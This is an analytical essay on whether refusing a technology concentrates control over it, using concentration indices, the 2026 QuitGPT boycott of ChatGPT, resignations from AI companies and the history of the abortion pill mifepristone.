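# Does public refusal of a technology concentrate control over it?

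## What it means to refuse a technology and to control it

Refusing a technology means declining to buy, use, build, sell, fund or permit it. Individuals and organised groups do this, as do governments acting under public pressure. The practice has a long history. Thomas Dekeyser, a geographer at the University of Southampton, said on a University of Minnesota Press podcast that his book *Techno-Negative* begins with machine-breakers in ancient Greece and ends with far-left groups that bombed computer companies in France in the 1980s. The best-known refusers, the Luddites, were English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. Much of the present argument is about artificial intelligence (AI). People cancel chatbot subscriptions, towns turn away data centres, and some campaigners want governments to ban the most ambitious systems.

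Critics of refusal often argue that it only leaves a technology to fewer and less accountable people. Others argue that refusal is how the public gains power over a technology. Both are claims about who ends up in control, so we should be able to test them against historical cases, provided we are clear about what "refuse" and "control" mean and what would count as evidence.

### The claim and its opposite

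The strongest form of the warning that refusal concentrates control has three premises. The first is that somebody will build the technology whatever the refusers do. The second is that the people who refuse are more scrupulous than average, so those who remain are less scrupulous on average. The third is that those who stay set terms that latecomers have to accept. If all three hold, refusers give up influence and get nothing for it.

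Dario Amodei accepts the first premise in *The Adolescence of Technology*, arguing that if every AI company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He runs Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to stop. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas describes the second premise, that restraint leaves the technology to less scrupulous developers, as a common view, but argues that it may be too pessimistic. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI*, worry that the scientists best placed to steer AI will give up on it and take no part. A forum post, *Why not just boycott LLMs?*, predicts that people who boycott large language models, the systems behind chatbots, will become irrelevant. The poster thinks this already happened to people who quit social media for good reasons and were no longer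 there to argue for them.

*The left is missing out on AI*, an essay by Dan Kagan-Kans in Transformer, gives the fullest version of the third premise. He quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who says that whoever reaches a big problem first sets the rules for debating it. But Kagan-Kans is mostly criticizing people who dismiss AI as fake, and he grants that disliking something is different from ignoring it. Someone can refuse to use chatbots and still lobby for a law about them. His only figure on abstention is that 44% of Republican political consultants use AI daily for work, compared with 28% of Democratic ones, which doesn't show who controls the tools.

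On the other side, Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) describes the machine-breakers as skilled workers who objected to a few business owners taking control of their livelihoods with the state's backing. It argues that being a Luddite today means rejecting the idea that companies alone decide how to deploy a technology. Britt Paris (2026), in *People Have the Right to Refuse AI*, argues that AI's spread is not inevitable if enough people decline it or divest. The journalist Brian Merchant, in *On Refusing AI*, writes that "there is great power in refusal" and cites localities that reject data centres, bans on AI-generated text in Wikipedia, and the 2023 strikes by American screenwriters and actors. In *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, his reply to Kagan-Kans, he adds that bills to rein in AI have found majority support in New York, Colorado and California.

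*Data Leverage* (2020) describes how the public could gain power over technology companies by withholding the data those companies need. In a "data strike", users stop using a service, delete their records or block tracking, which leaves the company with less data to train its systems. The strike works only if the missing data makes those systems noticeably worse, so heavy users have more influence than light ones. Deletion may achieve little unless regulators can force a company to retrain models already trained on the deleted records.

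The same reasoning extends to labour, money, land and legal permission, and it shows that the two sides really disagree about whether what the refuser withholds can be replaced. The warning looks sound if another worker, customer, county or country can readily provide it, but if nobody else can, the supplier has to bargain or stop.

### Who refuses, and what they refuse

Customers can refuse a technology by withholding their money, and workers by withholding their labour. Some workers decline to build the thing in the first place. Prospect describes architects and technology experts who will not design prisons or the algorithms that help to fill them, and who see that decision as a first step towards changing the system. Sellers can withdraw a product, and funders can end a grant. Unlike these groups, a government can bind people who disagree. Its ban applies to everyone within its borders,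 though not beyond them, whereas a boycott binds only those who join it.

What is refused matters as much as who refuses it. Scott Galloway's Resist and Unsubscribe campaign, discussed in The UCSD Guardian's *Sam Altman vs Elon Musk a failed bromance worth boycotting* (2026), targets subscription-driven consumer technology companies such as OpenAI. A customer who leaves OpenAI for a rival chatbot has refused a company but still uses the technology. Wikipedia's rule refuses one use of a technology. *The AI Resist List* objects to one design, the very large generative systems behind products like Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, and compares the term "AI" to "transportation", a word that covers both bicycles and rockets. The group Stop AI goes furthest, demanding in a text reproduced in *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* that the US government shut down OpenAI and permanently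 ban the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match people across most intellectual work.

Refusing a firm, a use, a design or a whole technology is likely to affect control in different ways. Refusing a firm sends its customers to other firms. Refusing a use shrinks one market but leaves the supplier free to sell elsewhere, while refusing a design may help whoever offers a different one. Only refusing the whole technology raises the question of whether anyone, at home or abroad, will keep making it. Selective adoption is a middle course in which people accept a technology only for some uses or on stated conditions.

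Many people who do not use a technology are not refusing it, so a count of non-users will overstate refusal. In *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), 40.5% of 373 Italians who did not use AI chatbots said they had never heard of them or did not know how to use them. The other 59.5% abstained deliberately, but that group includes people who saw no use for a chatbot.

### Two senses of control

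Much of the disagreement comes from confusing control over supply with control over one's own use. Control over supply is the power to decide what to build, who may have it, at what price and on what terms. Control over one's own use is the power of a person or group to decide whether and how a technology is used in their own life or work.

A group that refuses a technology can control its own use while others entirely control the supply, as with maize seed in Mexico. According to the OECD's *Concentration in Seed Markets*, farmers' own saved seed made up 64% of the country's maize seed by volume in 2016. Two multinational firms dominated the commercial market. A family that replants its own grain fully controls what goes into its field but has no say in what those firms breed or charge. Students in New York's Luddite Club, who give up their phones, are in much the same position with phone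 makers. The maize figures cover a single year, so they cannot show that seed-saving caused the multinationals to dominate the commercial market.

People who refuse a technology may also fail to control their own use of it. The artists in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) declined to use generative AI or took their art off searchable platforms, which the study treats as a way to reclaim agency. But *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) found that artists who disagreed with an employer or client about using the tools came under pressure to use them, and some had to. Dekeyser argues more broadly that work and social life now depend so heavily on computing that refusing it is far harder than refusal was for the Luddites. An opinion piece in Independent Australia concludes that deleting an app doesn't reduce the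 power of a few technology companies. That seems right about control over supply when few people delete the app, but deleting it can still be worthwhile for a person who wanted to be rid of it.

### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few organisations control supply. Economists usually measure it in one of two ways. The four-firm share, or C4, is the combined market share of the four largest firms. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent, which produce an HHI of 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of 100 firms with 1 per cent each scores 100.

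Unlike the C4, the HHI gives extra weight to large firms because it squares each firm's share. In an invented market where four firms have 20% each and twenty have 1% each, the C4 is 20 + 20 + 20 + 20 = 80%, and the HHI is 4 × 400 + 20 × 1 = 1,620. If one firm instead has 77% and twenty-three others have 1% each, the C4 is still 80%, but the HHI is 5,952. The table shows how three imaginary refusals would change the first market.

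| Situation | C4 | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Four firms at 20%, twenty at 1% | 80% | 1,620 |
| A boycott closes one large firm; its customers move to the other three | 81% | 2,153 |
| A boycott closes one large firm; its customers spread evenly over the twenty small ones | 62% | 1,280 |
| A costly safety rule closes the twenty small firms; the four large ones share their customers | 100% | 2,500 |

The two boycotts differ only in where the customers go, but they change concentration in opposite directions. In the first, the C4 hardly changes while the HHI rises by a third, which is a good reason to look at both measures.

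American competition authorities regard a market with an HHI between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated. These thresholds are conventions. Under the 2010 guidelines, the authorities presumed a merger illegal only if it left the HHI above 2,500, but in 2023 they lowered that figure to 1,800 (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

How a market's size is measured can affect concentration figures more than the choice of index. By value, the four largest firms held 81% of Mexico's maize seed market, and the HHI was 3,136. By volume, which gives cheap farm-saved seed its full weight, the figures were 32% and 470. Worldwide figures are even less reliable. The OECD cites one estimate that the four largest seed firms' share of the world market rose from 21% in 1994 to 54% in 2009. It warns that some estimates of total seed sales are too low, which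 inflates every share, and that sales figures give most weight to countries where seed is expensive. The United States, for example, accounts for about 40% of the world maize seed market by value but less than a quarter by volume.

Some kinds of control, such as state power, do not appear in either number. European governments controlled radio and television from the 1920s to the late 1980s, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Why left-wing parties are not pushing for GenAI*. A state broadcaster with no rivals scores 10,000, the same as a private monopolist. The OECD's data treat public plant-breeding institutes as firms, so Mexican wheat and barley, where one public institute dominates, score above 4,000. Whether that is worrying depends on whom the institute is accountable to.

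Both measures also miss control through patents. Suppose ten seed companies each have a tenth of the market and all license the same patented trait from one owner. The HHI is only 1,000, even though the owner can dictate terms to all ten. The measures miss foreign ownership too. When a company from abroad buys a domestic firm and keeps its market share, both measures stay the same, but the decisions move to another country.

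### What a case must show

A historical case counts as evidence on either side only if control over the technology changed, not just opinion about it. Merchant cites polls in which Americans are more concerned than enthusiastic about AI, but these provide little evidence about who decides what AI companies build. A contract clause that lets writers turn down a studio's software would be much better evidence.

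The refusal must also have led to the change through steps that can be traced. If a boycott helped the biggest firm, customers should have left its rivals first, and the rivals should then have shrunk or sold out. Concentration can easily cause a boycott instead, because people tend to boycott industries that a few companies already dominate.

The hardest requirement is a defensible counterfactual, an account of what would have happened to control if nobody had refused. Suppose an industry's HHI rises from 1,500 to 2,000 in a country with a large boycott, and from 1,500 to 2,300 over the same years in a similar country without one. The first rise alone would seem to support the warning, but the comparison suggests that the refusal may have slowed concentration. Two countries are seldom similar enough to settle the matter, but a case with no comparison to another place, another industry or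 an earlier trend is consistent with almost any explanation.

The historical record is also skewed. Maas points out in a Verfassungsblog essay that technologies nobody built are mostly forgotten, while the weapons that arms control failed to stop are remembered. His examples of unbuilt technologies include a Soviet forerunner of the internet, radiological "death dust" weapons and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. Observers also misread motives, assuming after the fact that an abandoned technology could never have worked. This bias favours the warning that refusal concentrates control, because the cases missing from the record are those where refusal ended a technology and left nothing for a smaller group to control.

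AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* tries to correct for this by collecting cases in which someone gave up a valuable technology because it might harm others. But a longer list can include doubtful cases. Maas counts the early electric car as a case of restraint because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine, but the poor batteries of the time are at least as likely to explain its decline.

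The other hazard is that many industries concentrate without any refusal. Enormous numbers of people took up social media, and a Lawfare essay argues that a technology that promised power to individuals ended up controlling them. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* describes AI as a form of power already held by the largest technology companies, at a time when most people were being urged to adopt it. So where refusal and concentration occur together, the industry might well have been just as concentrated without the refusal.

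## What happens when customers and employees leave

The best-known theoretical basis for the warning that refusal backfires is *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman. When an organisation gets worse, its customers or members can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice.

Hirschman began with a puzzle about the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad even though lorries were taking their freight. He thought competition had reduced the pressure on the railways to improve, contrary to what textbook economics predicted. The shippers who cared most about good service, and who would otherwise have made trouble for the managers, moved to lorries first. The lost revenue put little pressure on the managers either, because the government covered the railways' losses.

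When a product's quality falls, the first customers to leave can be those who valued it most, because they mind the decline more and will pay extra for something better. A price rise, by contrast, first drives away people who barely thought the product worth buying. Demanding customers leave over quality only if something better is on sale. If every alternative is cheaper and worse, they are likely to stay and press for improvements.

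Exit pushes a firm to improve only under fairly narrow conditions. Enough customers have to leave to hurt its income, but if they all leave at once, the firm may collapse before it can change. Hirschman thought a firm did best with a mixture of alert customers, whose departure warns the managers, and inert ones, whose money pays for fixing the problem. The firm must also be unable to replace the people it loses. He imagined several competitors with the same defect, each losing angry customers to the others and gaining theirs, so none has a reason to improve.

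When customers or employees leave, a firm faces less pressure if its income doesn't depend on them or if it is glad to see them go. Hirschman noted that some monopolists tolerate a little competition because it draws away their most troublesome customers. Latin American governments encouraged their opponents to go into exile for a similar reason.

He saw a boycott as a mix of exit and voice. Boycotters leave, but they announce why and offer to come back if the firm changes, so a boycott needs a demand that the firm can meet.

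Economists have since tested parts of the theory. In *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) treated complaints as part of a continuing relationship between a firm and its customers, and predicted more of them in concentrated markets. They found that people tweeted more to large American airlines when flights ran late, especially where the airline operated a large share of the flights. Airlines were also more likely to reply in those markets. In *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, Beard, Macher and Mayo showed that in theory more competition could lead to either more or fewer complaints, but they found considerable support for Hirschman in records of complaints about local telephone service.

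So a dominant firm does not necessarily ignore its customers. But replying to a tweet takes an airline little effort, and a complaint about a late flight is simpler than an objection to what a company builds or whom it sells to.

### Switching compared with giving up

Hirschman was interested in whether the organisation improves. Whether the market becomes more concentrated depends on which firm people leave and where they go next. If three firms have 60, 25 and 15 users, the HHI is 3,600 + 625 + 225 = 4,450. The table shows how the HHI changes when ten users leave in different ways.

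| What ten users do | Users left with each firm | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60, 25, 15 | 4,450 |
| Switch from the largest firm to the second | 50, 35, 15 | 3,950 |
| Switch from the smallest firm to the largest | 70, 25, 5 | 5,550 |
| Leave the largest firm and give up the technology | 50, 25, 15 | about 4,140 |
| Leave the second firm and give up the technology | 60, 15, 15 | 5,000 |
| Leave the smallest firm and give up the technology | 60, 25, 5 | about 5,250 |
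| Give up the technology, in proportion to each firm's size | 54, 22.5, 13.5 | 4,450 |

When s percentage points of the market move from a firm with share a to a firm with share b, the HHI changes by 2s(s − (a − b)). In the first switch, the change is 20 × (10 − 35) = −500. Switching away from the leader therefore reduces concentration as long as the share that moves is smaller than the gap between the two firms' shares. If 35 users switched, the firms would swap shares and the HHI would return to 4,450.

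Abstaining works differently because it shrinks the whole market, so every firm that loses no users gains share. When a few users abstain, the HHI falls only if they leave a firm whose percentage share is above the HHI divided by 100. Here that threshold is 44.5%, and only the largest firm is above it. When customers of either of the other two firms give up the technology, the market becomes more concentrated, even though the leader has gained no customers.

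If refusal takes customers from every firm in proportion to its market share, concentration doesn't change. The warning that refusal concentrates control therefore holds only if the people who refuse would otherwise have favored smaller suppliers. That is plausible where small firms attract customers with scruples, but it has to be shown in each case.

### The QuitGPT boycott

In early 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT was urging people to cancel their subscriptions to OpenAI's ChatGPT. Its supporters objected to, among other things, a $25 million political donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The boycott suddenly reached a much larger audience after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon at the end of February, when Anthropic had already refused similar terms.

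*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports data from the market research firm Sensor Tower. American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% from Friday to Saturday 28 February, and from then until 3 March they were three times the previous month's average. Downloads of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, rose 37% on the Friday and 51% on the Saturday. Claude rose to first in the American Apple App Store, from 124th a month earlier. Its revenue from subscriptions bought in the app also rose by at least a quarter on each of those two days, so some of the new users were willing to pay.

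Sensor Tower estimates that Claude first passed ChatGPT in daily American downloads on 2 March. A rival analytics firm, Appfigures, estimates that this happened on 28 February, according to The Daily Star's *Users are mass-uninstalling ChatGPT after Pentagon deal, data shows*. The disagreement shows that outsiders can measure such a boycott only roughly.

A large percentage rise in uninstalls can also involve few people if hardly anyone was uninstalling the app before. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday, but that left them only 2% below the previous week. Worldwide, ChatGPT's daily users rose 3% on the Monday while Claude's rose 10%, but Lee notes that ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times larger. On those figures, ChatGPT added roughly 18 times as many daily users as Claude (3% of 60 is 1.8, and 10% of 1 is 0.1).

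The organisers' counts are much harder to assess. A forum post, *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting chat gpt*, reproduces an appeal in which the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman says more than 700,000 people had joined the boycott. A comment under the post gives a figure of 1.2 million, citing the campaign's website. Neither figure comes with evidence that the people counted had been paying, or had stopped. Even if all 1.2 million left, they would be about 0.1% of the billion monthly users ChatGPT had by June.

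Bregman argued for the boycott on the grounds that switching took ten seconds and rival products were as good or better. That is true for someone using a phone app, but less so for an organisation that has built software around OpenAI's models. The forum poster who praised the appeal disclosed that their health organisation had received free credits from OpenAI and still used its model in a tool for clinical decisions.

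In early March OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced added wording in the contract against using the company's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. This change is the best evidence that the boycott achieved something. But journalists and some OpenAI staff were also criticising the deal at the time, so Altman would probably have faced pressure to amend it even if nobody had deleted the app. The boycotters may have contributed, but the timing alone can't show how much.

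Some evidence also points to the problem Hirschman described, in which competitors trade dissatisfied customers. According to the same comment that gives the figure of 1.2 million, Anthropic had agreed in December to let the US government use its systems for missile and cyber defence. Users who left OpenAI over surveillance had found a firm with a different policy, but switching did not help those who objected to all military work.

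The campaign was still going in June, when *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) described it as youth-led and concerned about OpenAI's power. That same month, ChatGPT became the fastest app to reach a billion monthly users, according to *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (TechSpot, 2026). Yet its market share was falling. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) names Google's Gemini as the main challenger. Sensor Tower attributed the decline to people moving to Gemini, Claude and xAI's Grok, according to the Lithuanian news article *Istorinis lūžis dirbtinio intelekto rinkoje* (Lrytas, 2026). By July, Makwana (2026) asked in *Is ChatGPT headed the way of MSN?* what a drop in paid subscriptions meant for the company.

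By the arithmetic above, a shift from the leader to much smaller rivals lowers concentration. But a leader with 45% of a market still contributes 2,025 points to the HHI by itself, more than the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. One of the main beneficiaries was Google, which dominates web search, but in an HHI for chatbots a user gained by Google counts the same as a user gained by a start-up.

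It is unclear how much of the shift came from the boycott. Gemini had no part in the Pentagon dispute, and its American downloads rose only 9% on the weekend when Claude's rose sharply. Gemini's later gains look more like the result of ordinary competition. The boycott seems to have introduced many Americans to Claude in a few days, but there is little sign that it reduced the total number of people using chatbots.

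### Giving up generative AI altogether

QuitGPT asked people to change supplier, but on 9 September 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked them to do without generative AI. Marcus (2026) argues in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* that the leading companies are doing something dangerous and irreversible without public consent and have no serious plan for the risks. He fears AI-designed pathogens, wars that start from AI-generated disinformation, and hacks that destroy critical infrastructure, though he doesn't expect AI to exterminate humanity.

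Marcus rejects a particular design, systems built around large language models, because their outputs are probabilistic and sometimes wildly wrong. He is content with search engines and route planners. He opposes a permanent ban and would lift the boycott once the companies could make their systems reliable. This offer to return makes it a boycott in Hirschman's sense.

A boycott of every supplier avoids one weakness of QuitGPT, because no firm can replace the customers it loses with people who have left its rivals. If enough people took part, the whole industry would have less money to spend on larger models.

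But Marcus's demand is much harder to meet than a change to a contract. He says the industry doesn't know how to make language models reliable, and he thinks it may have to start again with a different approach. A company that can't satisfy the boycotters in the next few years has little reason to negotiate with them and may look for other customers. Marcus seems to recognise this. He would prefer government action and calls a boycott a last resort, but he has lost faith in Washington in the three and a half years since he testified to the Senate. He answers the objection that China would carry on regardless by saying that the United States should make a deal with China. Consumers can't make that deal, so on this point his boycott still depends on governments.

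The two kinds of boycott could also work against each other. People who moved from ChatGPT to Claude in February for moral reasons are presumably more likely than most to join a later boycott of all chatbots. If they do, the smaller firm loses a larger fraction of its users than the leader does, as in the table's case where the HHI rises to 5,250. Nobody appears to have measured whether this has happened.

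### Withholding data

Customers also supply AI companies with data, which they can withhold in a data strike. A more aggressive tactic is data poisoning, in which people deliberately supply misleading or subversive material. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* describes fan fiction writers using both tactics. Some took their public stories down so that companies couldn't train on them, while others wrote sexually explicit stories to contaminate the training data. Computer scientists have built tools that help writers and visual artists protect their work from unauthorised training.

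The difference between abstaining and switching is especially clear with data. A learning system usually gains most from the first examples and less from each one after that. A company with data from millions of people loses little when a few thousand withdraw, but their data could be very useful to a competitor that has almost none.

In simulations published in 2021, Nicholas Vincent and Brent Hecht tested what they called "conscious data contribution", in which people give their data to a competitor of a company they object to. In some cases, when 20% of users did so, a small competitor got 80% of the way to the best performance the original company could reach. The simulated systems were much simpler than today's chatbots, which also need enormous computing power, so a rival with good data might still be unable to build one. Even so, the simulations suggest that people who want to weaken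 a dominant firm should take their data to someone else. Around the time of the February boycott, Anthropic released a memory import feature that made a small version of this easy by letting new users bring over what another chatbot had stored about them.

Withholding data from everyone could instead hurt newcomers most and give an advantage to established firms that collected the data before anyone objected. A company that copied a website in 2022 may still have the copy after the writers take their work down, but a company founded in 2026 can't get it. Deletion still restores some of the writers' control over future use, though they lose readers as well as scrapers.

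### Employees who resign

Hirschman's argument applies more strongly to employees than to customers. A customer of an AI company knows roughly what the public knows, but an employee may know that a test went badly or that managers overruled a warning. If the employees most worried about such things resign, the company loses the critics best placed to stop a mistake.

Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees would object to a dangerous release. If 40 of them resign and the company replaces them with people who would not object, the share of objectors falls from 10% to 6%. The company is as large as before, and management can win the next dispute more easily. The outcome is different if the 40 are hard to replace, because their departure then slows the work, or if they can do more about the problem from outside.

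There were several resignations of this kind in the autumn of 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. He called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls, according to Digital Market Reports. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged others to follow in a post titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

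When Coxon left, he wrote in a post, reproduced by Marcus, that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%, and said that Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.

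Marcus published his call for a boycott the same day and cited Hubinger's statement, which he said had over 28 million views, as a reason to act. So a resignation helped prompt a public admission from someone who had stayed, which then helped prompt a call for a consumer boycott. This doesn't fit very well with Hirschman's basic model, in which people who leave take their voice with them. Coxon probably reached more people by leaving than he could have as an employee, but his warning was so hard to dismiss partly because a colleague who still worked there confirmed it.

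Hirschman himself saw the case for resigning publicly in protest. Writing during the Vietnam War, he discussed officials who opposed the war but stayed in Lyndon Johnson's administration. Their colleagues came to see them as the house dissenters, whose objections were predictable and so could be discounted. Their presence also let the rest of the administration feel they had heard both sides. An AI company's safety staff could end up in the same position. Their work may reassure customers and regulators even when managers ignore their advice.

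He also explained why people stay anyway. A shopper who stops buying a bad car is free of it, but an official who resigns over a war still lives in the country fighting it. When an organisation can do serious harm to everyone, leaving doesn't protect its members, and the worse it becomes, the more they feel they have to stay to prevent something worse. This is probably the best argument for staying at a company that might build a dangerous AI. It is also easy to abuse, because it sets no point at which someone should leave. Someone who finds it convincing could decide in advance what would change their mind, such as a release over the safety team's objections, and resign if it happens.

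Employees can have great power when they act together. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to resign and join Microsoft. The threat worked because the company could not have replaced that many specialists, and Altman was back within days. Most of the directors who had voted to remove him left, so the employees' action did not spread control more widely.

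Departing staff can also start competitors. A group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because of disagreements over safety, and five years later customers who left OpenAI moved to Anthropic. By any measure of market share, those resignations made the industry less concentrated. They also added another company to the race to build more powerful models, and that race was one of Coxon's reasons for resigning.

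Future resignations may have less influence if employees' skills become less scarce. AI companies are increasingly using their own models for research, which may make employees easier to do without.

### Has the left walked away from AI?

A political movement can leave a debate much as an employee leaves a firm. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has accused the American left of having "completely abdicated" its role in discussing humanity's long-term future. Dan Kagan-Kans develops the charge in his *Transformer* essay. He quotes four left-wing magazines, *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1*, which all describe chatbots as machines that predict or recombine text without understanding it. He traces the idea to the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors, who called such systems "stochastic parrots" in a 2021 paper.

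He objects that this description makes political work seem unnecessary. If AI is a fraud or a bubble, it will collapse by itself, and nobody needs to regulate it or prepare for unemployment. He cites a prediction that progress would stall, which *n+1* published in the autumn of 2025, weeks before several companies released much better models.

Part of his explanation fits Hirschman closely. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at the University of Cambridge, told him that the researchers most optimistic about rapid progress have disproportionately moved to industry, partly because their work needs so much computing power. The academics who remain are more sceptical on average, and people who trust universities more than companies hear mainly from these academics. Others withdraw because of hostility; Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, said he would post less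 on the social network Bluesky because discussing AI there was so fraught.

Kagan-Kans grants that politicians on the left have done better than its intellectuals. He mentions Senator Bernie Sanders, who has warned of AI's dangers, and Alex Bores, a New York legislator who ran for Congress on regulating it and said his constituents kept raising the subject. These exceptions weaken the charge considerably, since elected politicians are far more able than magazine writers to change who controls AI.

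Brian Merchant replied that the left is winning the debate. In *The Critics are Right*, Catherine Bracy, who runs the Californian advocacy group TechEquity, calls his rebuttal persuasive but mostly sides with Kagan-Kans. Her group leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning organisations that has made progress on AI rules in California. Yet she credits much of the movement's success with the public to the AI industry's bad behaviour. She also thinks progressives talk too much about corporate power and too little about children, relationships and what it means to be human, which she thinks the right has addressed far better.

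Bracy also thinks the argument over whether chatbots really understand anything hardly matters politically, because the technology is already changing society. Her coalition partly supports this view, since people can think AI is overrated and still campaign for rules about how employers and landlords use it. The danger Kagan-Kans describes is greatest for those who conclude that there is nothing to campaign about, but he does not estimate how many people do.

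Some people withdraw from the argument completely. Chad Whitacre, who spent years looking for ways to pay volunteers who maintain open-source software, announced in May 2026 that he was returning to a life largely without screens. The programmer Simon Willison thought AI was making this problem even harder to solve. Willison (2026) was glad that the Open Source Endowment, a fund for such software, would continue without Whitacre, but wrote that he would very much miss Whitacre's voice online.

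## Who takes over when companies stop selling a contested product

Campaigners who want a product off the market often put pressure on the seller, because a company can usually replace customers who leave, but its customers may not find another seller if it withdraws. Sceptics expect this to backfire. They argue that pressure works best on a firm with other products and a reputation to lose, so that firm stops selling. People still want the product, so a firm that the campaigners can't hurt supplies it instead, with fewer competitors and less reason to listen to critics.

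A company gains by withdrawing a contested product if it earns less profit from that product than a boycott would cost it on everything else it sells. A large company will therefore often withdraw a contested product that is a minor part of its business. A company that sells nothing else has no other sales to lose, and the people who object to its product were never going to buy it. Campaigners can still put pressure on it through its suppliers, its regulators or the courts.

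The later steps are less certain. A patent may prevent anyone else from supplying the product, or several firms may step in instead of one. The company that withdrew may also have sold so little that nobody needs to replace it.

### The abortion pill

Mifepristone, first called RU-486, ends an early pregnancy by blocking the hormone progesterone. Chemists at the French company Roussel Uclaf first made it in 1980. The West German chemicals group Hoechst owned 54.5% of Roussel, and the French state owned 36%.

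*A Political History of RU-486* (Charo, 1991) describes how American opponents of abortion pressured both companies. The National Right to Life Committee threatened to boycott any firm that developed the drug. It had already boycotted the American drug maker Upjohn for two years, until Upjohn stopped all research on abortion drugs in 1985. Upjohn blamed regulation and lawsuits, but several people in the field thought the boycott had worked.

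Hoechst had far more to lose than to gain from selling the pill. It made a quarter of its $23 billion in sales in the United States, so a boycott that cut its American sales by even 1% would have cost it about $58 million in revenue. Roussel's vice-chairman, Pierre Joly, said the company had decided to sell the pill at cost. Hoechst's reputation was also unusually vulnerable because its predecessor, I.G. Farben, had made cyanide gas for the Nazi death camps, and protesters compared the pill to the gas. Hoechst's chief executive gave a moral reason as well, saying that an abortion pill violated the company's commitment to supporting life.

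France approved the abortion pill on 23 September 1988. Roussel's management voted on 21 October to withdraw it and announced the decision five days later. The Los Angeles Times article *French Drug Firm Bows to Protest, Halts Abortion Pill* reported that the company had received thousands of letters of protest and that its spokesmen did not rule out selling the rights to another manufacturer.

The suspension lasted two days. The French health minister, Claude Evin, told Joly that the government could transfer the patent to another company, and on 28 October Roussel agreed to resume sales. Evin called the pill "the moral property of women". Roussel's chairman, Edouard Sakiz, had voted for the withdrawal but was delighted by the order because the government now bore the responsibility. Some observers suspected that he and Evin had arranged the episode, but both men denied it.

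Evin's threat kept the drug on sale in France but did not make it available in the United States. Charo reports that at least six groups of financiers were seriously interested in forming a company to sell it there, but Roussel would not license it to them. She thought that "only a small, single-product company could withstand these pressures". There was demand for the drug and there were willing successors, but Roussel held the patent and could keep all of them out.

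Supporters of the drug then copied their opponents' methods. Ms.'s *Twenty-Five Years of Mifepristone* describes how the Feminist Majority Foundation, which now publishes the magazine, collected 700,000 petitions in under four years. The foundation also pledged to boycott Roussel and Hoechst if they kept the drug out of the United States. Hoechst now faced a possible boycott whatever it did, and in 1994 Roussel gave the American rights to the Population Council, a non-profit research organisation.

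The Council tested the drug on 2,121 women at 17 American centres and licensed it to Danco Laboratories, a new company with no other product. Danco depended on other firms to make the drug. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judged it approvable in 1996, but the Hungarian company due to make it pulled out the next year. Danco eventually found a manufacturer in Shanghai, and the FDA approved the drug on 28 September 2000.

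Hoechst gave up the rest of the business in 1997, after American campaigners called for a boycott of its new allergy drug, Allegra. "Hoechst cannot take the risk of a US boycott," a spokeswoman told the *Wall Street Journal*. The Pharma Letter reported that Hoechst would transfer all the non-American patents and its stock, free of charge, to a new company run by Sakiz. The physician André Ulmann describes this firm, Exelgyn, as another single-product company in *The Development of Mifepristone (RU486), 1980 to 2023*. Exelgyn soon won approval for the pill in a dozen European countries where Roussel had not sought it.

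Charo's prediction was therefore right on both sides of the Atlantic. In the United States, Danco was the only supplier of mifepristone for abortion for eighteen and a half years, until the FDA approved a generic version from GenBioPro in April 2019. By 2023 GenBioPro said it supplied about two-thirds of the market, which would mean the HHI had fallen from 10,000 to about 5,600. The FDA approved a second generic, from Evita Solutions, in September 2025. Like Danco, both are small specialist companies. The large manufacturers that make most generic drugs have stayed away, much as the sceptics would expect.

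Roussel was the only supplier before the boycott, so the boycott did not create the monopoly. With a patent, Roussel would have been the only supplier in America too. According to Ulmann, patents on the drug had expired by 2007, so only the twelve years of monopoly after that need another explanation. The boycott threat is one possible explanation. Another is that the FDA restricted who could dispense the pill, which made the market less attractive to newcomers.

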